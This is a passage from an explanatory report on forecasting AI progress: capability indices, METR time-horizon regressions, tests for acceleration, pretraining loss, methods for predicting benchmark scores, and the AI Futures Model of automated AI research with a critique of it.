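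The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 20 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. An earlier version of the index had GPT-5 at 2.7, as Lewis points out, so it makes no sense to call one system "10% more able" than another.

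The benchmarks used to test different systems must also overlap. Suppose ten old systems were tested only on old benchmarks and ten new systems only on new ones. Adding 50 points to every ability and difficulty in the new group would not make the fit worse, so the data would not show how far apart the groups are. Testing one system on both sets of benchmarks would fix the distance between the groups, but not the size of a point in the new group relative to the old one. Testing a second system with a different ability on both sets would fix that too, as would testing several systems from each group on the same benchmark. GPT-4 and Mythos do not need to share a benchmark if systems released between them connect their results, but when there are few links, an error in one of them shifts the estimates for a whole group.

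### What a Bayesian version adds

The standard fit gives one best value for each ability, while a Bayesian fit gives a posterior distribution. A system with three scores therefore gets a wider credible interval than a similar one with thirty. The Bayesian fit needs a prior, and for a new system the developer's previous release is a natural starting point.

Suppose the previous release had an ability of 150 and the prior for its successor is 155, with a standard deviation of 5. The first benchmark result implies an ability of 170, with a standard deviation of 10. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one over its variance, here 0.04 and 0.01. The posterior mean is 158 and its standard deviation is 4.5. If six independent results each implied 170 with the same standard deviation of 10, the posterior mean would be 164 and its standard deviation 3.2. The prior therefore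 has the most influence just after a launch, when interest in the system's ability is greatest.

Bayesian models can also estimate several abilities at once. A single ability cannot describe both people and AI systems, because most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles that many systems fail and close to chance on GPQA, where the systems do well. An extension of the ECI from late August 2026 has four abilities and includes nine groups of people as test takers, from average people to committees of experts. Its equation has this form:

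expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The θs are the test taker's four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights on them, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. The score is above the midpoint only if the weighted total of the abilities exceeds d, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The estimation did not converge for an alternative version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once.

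The average test taker had only about six scores, so many different sets of abilities and weights fitted equally well. The model therefore used two priors. One required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and the other made each release in a model family likely, but not certain, to improve on the one before. With both priors, all ten estimation runs produced the same four abilities. The model also predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability.

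| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI systems in August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | None left |
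| Older question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Not tested | No projection |

The projections extend the record on each scale at its pace over a year and a half. The result for science is partly due to such tests rewarding recall across a whole field. Skilled generalists score 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, less than they would get by guessing.

Four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which fits the scores as well as the first and puts the best AI systems in the same place but moves the human groups. In this second solution, the best systems are about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but are still below average people on fluid intelligence. The six-to-four split does not give the first solution a 60% probability, because where a run ends up largely depends on its starting point, and a run that settles on one solution rarely crosses to the other. More human test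 results would help most, since the human levels for agentic tasks are based on a handful of measurements. Even within the first solution, the 95% intervals for the crossing dates span several years, and the builders had not yet backtested the projections.

### Predicting time horizons from ability scores

Developers usually publish benchmark results when they launch a system, but METR needs time to measure its horizon. A regression on systems that have both numbers can fill the gap:

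ln h = a + bC

In February 2026, one forecaster applied this method to two new systems, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The ability scores came from ten hard benchmarks, and the regression used eight systems from 2025. The method gave Codex a horizon close to the guesses of the forecaster's Twitter followers and Opus a much longer one. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering results, and used judgement to lower the estimate for Opus.

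| System | Crowd's mean guess | Forecaster's adjusted guess | METR's measurement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours (3.2 to 14) |

The adjusted guesses were slightly closer than the crowd's for both systems and put them in the right order. But METR's intervals contain all four guesses, so the comparison is weak evidence for either method. The scores were also sensitive to new data. When Google published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro shortly afterwards, refitting the model lowered the estimated difficulty of one of the main benchmarks, raised that of another, and put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although METR's measured horizon for Opus is twice as long as Codex's.

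Donahue made a similar live forecast on 7 April, before METR had measured Claude Mythos. A line fitted to 14 recent systems predicted about 16 hours. When Donahue left out one system at a time and predicted it from the rest, the median error was 9%, compared with at least 28% for regressions on single benchmarks. This is an easier test than forecasting, because most of the omitted systems lie between others in the data. The fitted line gave Opus 4.6, the strongest system in the data, about nine hours instead of the measured 12.

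In Donahue's regression, the horizon doubles with roughly every 11 points of ability. Ability scores based on developers' own results differ from those based on outside tests by about six to 11 points, so mixing the two could change a predicted horizon by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR eventually found a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Mythos, at the upper end of what METR could measure. That result counts against the 10.5 hours Donahue got from single benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the 16-hour forecast or the 27 hours from a curve through all 19 systems is more accurate.

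### Testing for a change of pace

The simplest test for acceleration compares one trend line with two that meet at a break date T:

C = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b. Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, as a reader objected in a comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. Statisticians therefore penalize each extra parameter. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, two lines fitted to 15 data points must reduce the squared error by about 30% to justify the extra slope and the break date.

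The alternative is to score the curves on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's April 2026 test compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data, scored it on the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

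An index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Even for the other three measures, the success of the two lines is partly due to hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before they existed, so the method would not have predicted the break.

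### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a later break at a single company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The confidence interval covers only the random error under one set of analysis choices. METR allowed for more uncertainty in its overall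 judgement that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, adding that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Anthropic's own calculations in April were also sensitive to such choices, giving factors from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the break date.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope could fit the public models alone, but does not fit the internal ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well. A forecast based on that fit would extend only that smaller slope, since the jump happened once.

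METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor a year later. Each company's trend changed only once, so Anthropic's change may simply reflect a later start on large-scale reasoning training. If so, its models should keep improving at the new rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up again as the assistants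 improve, which is why some forecasters shortened their timelines after the assessment.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure that needs no benchmarks. Before a company trains a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, it trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss is the average log score of these predictions on text kept out of the training data, and lower is better.

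In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these losses and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. With the loss in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

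Improvement in loss and in benchmark scores has accelerated at different times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but ability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so loss did not reflect the acceleration of 2024.

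In 2026 the opposite happened. The loss showed a break, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching one. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The sevenfold change may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the slope should fall again once that backlog is used up. The data may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the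 earlier progress and make the break look sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

On 4 December Anthropic published a loss curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Comparing loss levels between companies is harder because they use different text and tokens.

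### Scales without a natural unit

We can say that progress has doubled its pace only if a one-point gain means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the ability scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. If ability rises by ten points every year, progress looks steady. But if we relabel the scale so that higher points count for more, the same progress appears to accelerate. Both scales rank the systems in the same order, and benchmark scores alone cannot show which scale is right.

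In the ECI, the logistic curve determines the distances between ability scores. On any benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well but give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because even replacing the ability scores with ranks leaves the broad picture much the same (the correlation is about 0.97).

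A more serious difficulty is that people design benchmarks to tell current systems apart. If new benchmarks cover narrower and narrower ranges of real ability, small improvements can look large. The slope α can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of exactly the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the systems but not how far apart they are. METR's tasks and the ECI's benchmarks may share such distortions, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

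A likely example is the range between two and 30 minutes on METR's scale, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. The longest horizon rose from about four minutes in late 2023 to 39 minutes in December 2024, so the leading systems crossed most of this range in the year when the trend steepened. The range cannot explain the fast growth since then, which occurred at longer horizons.

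The best reply is to compare how long different developers take to cover the same part of the scale, because relabelling the scale can't change those times. In Donahue's data, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both had an ability of 150 in spring 2025. Anthropic reached 168 six months later with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI took eight months to pass that level. This reasoning also applies to the break in 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had similar scores that year, so a distortion in that part of the scale should have made both companies appear to speed up, but nostalgebraist found a break only for OpenAI.

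Comparing developers over the same stretch of the scale can show that one company sped up relative to another, but not that the whole field sped up, because then there is no slower developer to compare it with. Anthropic's gain on its competitors since late 2025 is therefore more reliable evidence of acceleration than the 1.4-fold speed-up METR found across all developers, part of which could still be an artifact of the scale.

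## Predicting scores on single benchmarks from past results and from text

An ability score combines many benchmarks, but forecasting questions are often about only one, such as whether any system will pass 90% on a particular coding test by the end of next year. A forecaster can answer by extrapolating from past scores on the benchmark, or by having a language model estimate the result from a written description of the test.

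### Forecasting the next score in a series

Suppose a system scored 60%, 64% and 70% on three yearly editions of a test. For the fourth, the historical mean predicts 65%, the persistence forecast 70%, and a linear trend fitted by least squares 75%. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new score, so older scores count for less. If it moves halfway each time, it predicts 66%. A variant, damped Holt, also follows the trend but gradually flattens it. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from recent values or changes and from its own recent errors. A pretrained time-series model, such as Chronos-2, is a neural network already trained on many other series, so it can extend a new one without further fitting.

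*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compared these methods on 19 versions of open-weight language models and 12 sets of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, court citations and software vulnerabilities. The researchers scored each model separately on the questions from each year or month to produce a time series. In their rolling test, they gave each method at least five years or 12 months of scores, used it to predict the next one, then moved forward one period and repeated the process. They also ran the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that regularly adds new problems, using published results for 28 models.

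| Method | Yearly error (points) | Monthly error (points) | LiveCodeBench, monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Damped Holt | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Persistence had about a third less error than the historical mean at yearly resolution and about a fifth less at monthly resolution. On the 12 sets, every method that models the series beat persistence on monthly data, probably because a month contains few questions and smoothing averages out some of the noise. The historical mean does badly because it gives old results as much weight as recent ones. On one set of research papers, it predicted that the same Llama model would be the best of the 19 in all 11 test years, but a Qwen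 model was the best in ten of them.

The AI systems in this study stayed the same while the questions changed, so the errors show how well an old score predicts performance on newer questions. The best score by any system, however, can only rise, so a persistence forecast of it is never too high and often far too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the start and end of that year. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, went from 72% to 81%, and the mathematics test FrontierMath from 24% to 41%. Cybench, on cybersecurity, went from 35% to 82%, and OSWorld, on computer use, from 24.5% to 73%. Persistence forecasts for these four benchmarks would have been 30 points too low on average, compared with an average error of two points in the yearly test of unchanging systems.

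### Why a bounded score needs an S-shaped curve

Forecasting the best score therefore requires a trend, but a straight line soon passes 100%, as it does for GPQA. If the best score is 20%, 50% and 80% in successive years, the odds are 1 to 4, 1 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they quadruple again, the next score is 94%, whereas a line predicts 110%. Steady growth in log odds produces an S-shaped logistic curve, which can also have a floor and a ceiling:

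s(t) = c + (L − c) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here c is the score from guessing, L is the ceiling, k is how fast the score rises, and m is the date at which the score is halfway between c and L. The ceiling can be below 100% because some questions have wrong reference answers.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three shapes to the best score so far on each benchmark between 2020 and 2025: this curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, which levels off more slowly than it takes off. It chooses among them with the Akaike information criterion, which is similar to the Bayesian information criterion. Benchmarks passed 90% at different times, so a single curve cannot fit them all.

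The ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost exactly exponential:

s(t) ≈ c + (L − c) e^(−km) e^(kt)

The data then determine k and the product (L − c)e^(−km), but not L and m separately. For example, halving the distance from floor to ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by (ln 2)/k leaves this part of the curve unchanged. A forecast of where scores on a new benchmark will level off is therefore mostly an assumption until their growth visibly slows.

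### Backtests with compute and release dates

Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of from the date. In 2024, David Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His average error was six percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in a combined score, so a benchmark that tests one narrow skill is harder to forecast than a broad one.

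A backtest from 2025 compared six methods on 38 models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, similar to a joint ability score, and converted it into a benchmark score. The same team's live forecast for SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 85% for agents with carefully tuned tools and prompts and 55% for general-purpose ones. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%, so the higher forecast was about four points too high. As the 30-point gap between the two forecasts illustrates, a score depends heavily on the software around the model, so a forecast that does not specify that software is hard to judge right or wrong.

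Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger backtest in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of open-weight models and six benchmarks to estimate the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of this score against the logarithm of compute, using models from one period, and checked what share of models from the next three months scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, too many newer models scored above the curve, so models were getting better results from the same compute over time.

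The gap between the intended and actual shares averaged 2.2 points over all six, against 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute. But Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so Owen's errors are a better guide to how far forecasts will miss when developers train larger models than before.

All these methods also assume that the test stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines what happens when a new version replaces an old one. In six systems tested on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, scores appeared to shift by a constant amount in log odds, but not in percentage points. For METR's time horizons, the slope from version 1.0 to version 1.1 is 1.2 on the logarithmic scale, based on seven systems (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the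 old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this would mistake part of the difference for faster progress.

### Predicting scores from a description of the task

A new benchmark has no past scores to extrapolate from. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a description of a test and predicts the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or GPT-4o achieved on it. The descriptions cover the task, the source of the data, the scoring method and the prompting, but leave out the dataset's name and all results. The team collected 2,290 description-score pairs from published papers.

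The best predictor, GPT-5, had an average error of 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Always guessing the average score of the test set gives errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points on a subset where the constant guess was off by 21.7. Predictions that are off by 15 points on average are too imprecise to forecast whether a system will pass a threshold, but they can help a researcher tell an easy test from a hard one before building either.

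The predictions change sensibly with the design of a test. When Park and colleagues increased the number of answer options from two to 20 and changed nothing else, the predicted score fell in all 50 examples, by 15.6 points on average. They also examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores. In about a third, GPT-5's prediction was too close to the score expected from random guessing, and in another third GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps of reasoning.

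### Ranking AI systems by name

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave language models the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions, and asked what share of a benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. Three leading models put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 64% for always ranking the newer system higher. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well with only the system's name (81.7%) as with the full description (82.0%).

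The estimate can serve as a prior, which the system's graded answers then update. Shan and colleagues first pull the estimate q a quarter of the way towards 50%, giving m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5), and then count it as four answers:

predicted accuracy = (correct answers + 4m) / (answers seen + 4)

If the language model estimates 90%, m is 80%. If the system then gets one of its first three questions right, the prediction falls to (1 + 3.2)/7, or 60%. After about seven answers, the choice of prior hardly matters. In a live competition with hidden benchmarks, the method had an average Brier score of 0.199 over 39 cases before seeing any answers, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast.

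### Predicting the rest of a training run

Training a model produces a log of its loss or reward, and a developer who can predict how a run will end can stop unpromising runs early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 public training runs. They gave each forecasting method the first fifth of a run and had it predict the rest. They also gave the language models among these methods the run's settings, description and code. The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error of persistence, which repeats the last observed value, so a score of zero means the forecast was no better than persistence.

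On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill of 0.66, meaning its typical error was about a third of the persistence baseline's. The best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, reached 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Adding three similar past runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%, whereas letting the models run code and search the literature made little difference.

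Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts for AI research agents, which try to improve a result over many hours. Each curve records the best score an agent has reached so far. Across eight sources, no forecaster beat persistence, which simply repeats the last value, on a single agent's run. The skill was −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.05 for Claude Opus 5, with intervals that included zero. The curves have long flat stretches, during which the models predicted gains that did not occur. The best score on a public benchmark also rises in steps, so persistence is hard to beat over a few weeks, although it fails badly over a year.

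Pooling runs improved the predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the median final score on each task from the first fifth of all the runs with a skill of 0.33, no better than a simple statistical baseline. It outperformed the best baseline at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.54.

### Results the predicting model may have seen

A language model's training data may have included the results, in which case its forecast is partly recall. Park and colleagues removed names and results from their descriptions. Of 60 descriptions checked, one failed to hide the dataset and none revealed the score. They also replaced GPT-5's built-in web search with a restricted one, after finding that the original made about 70% of the source papers identifiable.

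GPT-5's error was almost the same for the 2025 papers, which appeared after its training data ended, as for the earlier ones. But Zhang and Stadie prove that equal scores before and after a training cutoff cannot rule out leakage, because the older questions might have been harder and leakage might have hidden the difference. Park and colleagues provide better evidence by having GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its error was 15.0 points, against 25.5 for the constant guess.

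Shan and colleagues' main result is more likely to reflect information the models saw in training, because all the systems behind the 77% to 80% came out before the models' training data ended. On eight benchmarks released after Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff, the model ordered only two percentage points more pairs correctly than ranking by release date did (90% interval −1 to +6). The model was given no sample questions in this test, but the result still suggests that the method would order far fewer pairs correctly on a new benchmark.

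The drop does not prove that Claude's earlier success came from recall. Shan and colleagues also tested a regression on each system's name, developer and release date, which has no training text to recall. Its accuracy fell about as much as Claude's for systems released after the cutoff, so newer systems are probably harder to rank. Using published scores on other benchmarks worked best for these systems, putting 83% of pairs in the right order. This result favours joint ability scores over a language model's memory as a basis for prediction.

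Leakage between related training runs can greatly inflate a predictor's measured skill. One specialised predictor in Zhao and colleagues' study had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same experiment as the test run, and 0.28 when it did not. The team therefore avoided splitting related runs between training and test data, and also trained 72 small models. Some of these runs included a code change that took effect only after the part the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end lower in all 36 pairs that differed in this change, while picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs. Because all 36 pairs involve the same code change, they are not independent successes.

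### Data needs and distance ahead

Both methods have modest data needs, except that curves against compute require figures that leading AI companies seldom publish. The tests cover short distances.

| Method | Data it needs | Distance tested |
|---|---|---|
| Time-series methods | At least five yearly or 12 monthly scores for the same system | One year or one month |
| S-shaped curve against compute | Scores and training compute for many models | Three months at familiar amounts of compute |
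| Release date, converted through an ability measure | Dated scores on several benchmarks | About a year, in the live SWE-bench forecast |
| Language model with a task description | A detailed description of the test | None, since the scores already existed |
| Language model with a system's name | The name, usually with sample questions | None, since the systems already existed |
| Language model with a training log | The first fifth of the log, settings and code | The remaining four fifths of the run |

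The language models in these studies predicted unseen results of existing systems or of training runs already under way. None of the three studies tested predictions for systems whose training had not yet begun, although forecasting next year's best score usually requires such predictions.

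## Simulating the automation of AI research

In 2020, when there were far fewer benchmark results to extrapolate, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, from the computation needed to train it. Cotra used the human brain to estimate this requirement, and expressed it as a probability distribution because it was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. She then projected how much a developer would spend on training, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute that a developer can afford in a given year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the distribution below this amount. The median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*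 (2025), which introduces a successor to Cotra's model.

In a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged two of Cotra's inputs, spending and the price of computation, to be pretty close. Her figure for algorithmic progress was much too low, at 30% a year against an actual 200%. Over five years, annual growth of 30% multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and annual growth of 200% multiplies it by 243, so this input alone made her forecast of affordable effective compute about 65 times too low by 2025. The 30% figure came mainly from one paper, which measured progress on a single image-recognition benchmark. The corrected rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that most of the gains may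 come from better data.

Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop in which AI takes over research tasks and so speeds up AI progress. Davidson's original parameters gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback loop but estimates the compute requirement from benchmark trends instead of from the brain.

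### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting nonprofit founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its model, published in December 2025, forecasts a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which would leave the company with no need for human researchers because it also matches the best of them in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

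The model measures capability by effective compute:

E = C × S

C is the computing power used for training and S is software efficiency, which rises as developers find better training methods. If a company trains with four times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises 12-fold.

The December version estimates how much effective compute (E) an automated coder needs by relating E to METR's 80% time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would require, for which Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work, and the shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite.

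The next part of the model converts AI's abilities into research speed. The share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as E grows. Different tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones AI cannot do slow the whole project. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns. By default, the model takes the square root of total coding labour, so 100 times as many coders count as ten times as much labour.

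Experiments need computers as well as code. The model combines coding labour L and experiment compute K into experiment throughput X:

X = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes the two inputs slight complements. If a is 0.5 and K stays fixed, ten times as much L multiplies throughput by only 2.9, and unlimited L multiplies it by at most about 88. The actual ceiling is very uncertain. The modellers' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the present speed.

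Research effort R is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken. The model extrapolates beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get roughly 50 times as much value from each experiment, but no data exist to check this.

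Software efficiency then grows according to a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Suppose β is 1 and AI permanently doubles research effort. Software improves twice as fast at first, but the growth rate has returned to normal by the time S is twice what it would otherwise have been. Research effort has to keep rising for the speed-up to last.

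After AI has replaced human researchers, its own improvement can produce that rise. If each doubling of S also produces m doublings of research taste, and computing power stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar condition, that a single parameter, r, must exceed 1. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, successive doublings of research speed get faster in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Many of the remaining runs reach superintelligence within a few years because computing power keeps growing.

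Only some of the model's 33 parameters are based on data. For the others, each forecaster gives a probability distribution based on intuition. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every parameter, calculating the resulting path of AI progress and recording when each milestone arrives. The model's probability of an automated coder by a given date is the share of runs that have produced one by then. Some parameters are correlated, so a run with fast progress in coding is also likely to have fast progress in research taste.

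The date of the automated coder depends most on how strongly the horizon trend bends upwards, the trend's present doubling time, and the horizon an automated coder needs. Changing the first parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results using their own judgement. In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder with Lifland's parameters, but his published forecast was mid-2032. He added the delay mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data.

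### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

Lifland had reason to expect errors. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with an earlier timelines model. That model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, which is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. One version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the required length and assumed the trend would speed up as AI began to help with research.

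Later that year, the blogger titotal argued in a long critique that the model assumed faster-than-exponential growth with little empirical support, and that this assumption made the forecast depend only weakly on the data.

The arithmetic of such curves supports the second point. Suppose the horizon doubles in the next five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, after which the horizon is infinite whatever its starting value. A system with a horizon of one hour would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 34 months. If its true horizon were only one minute, it would take less than 42 months. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same growth would take 55 months from one hour and 84 from one minute. A 60-fold error in the measured horizon therefore shifts the accelerating forecast by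 about seven months and the exponential one by almost two and a half years.

Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed with titotal about method. The argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite is a reasonable case for an upward bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Jonas Moss later analysed METR's data and found almost no information about the date there either. METR's exponential trend had at least predicted some later measurements.

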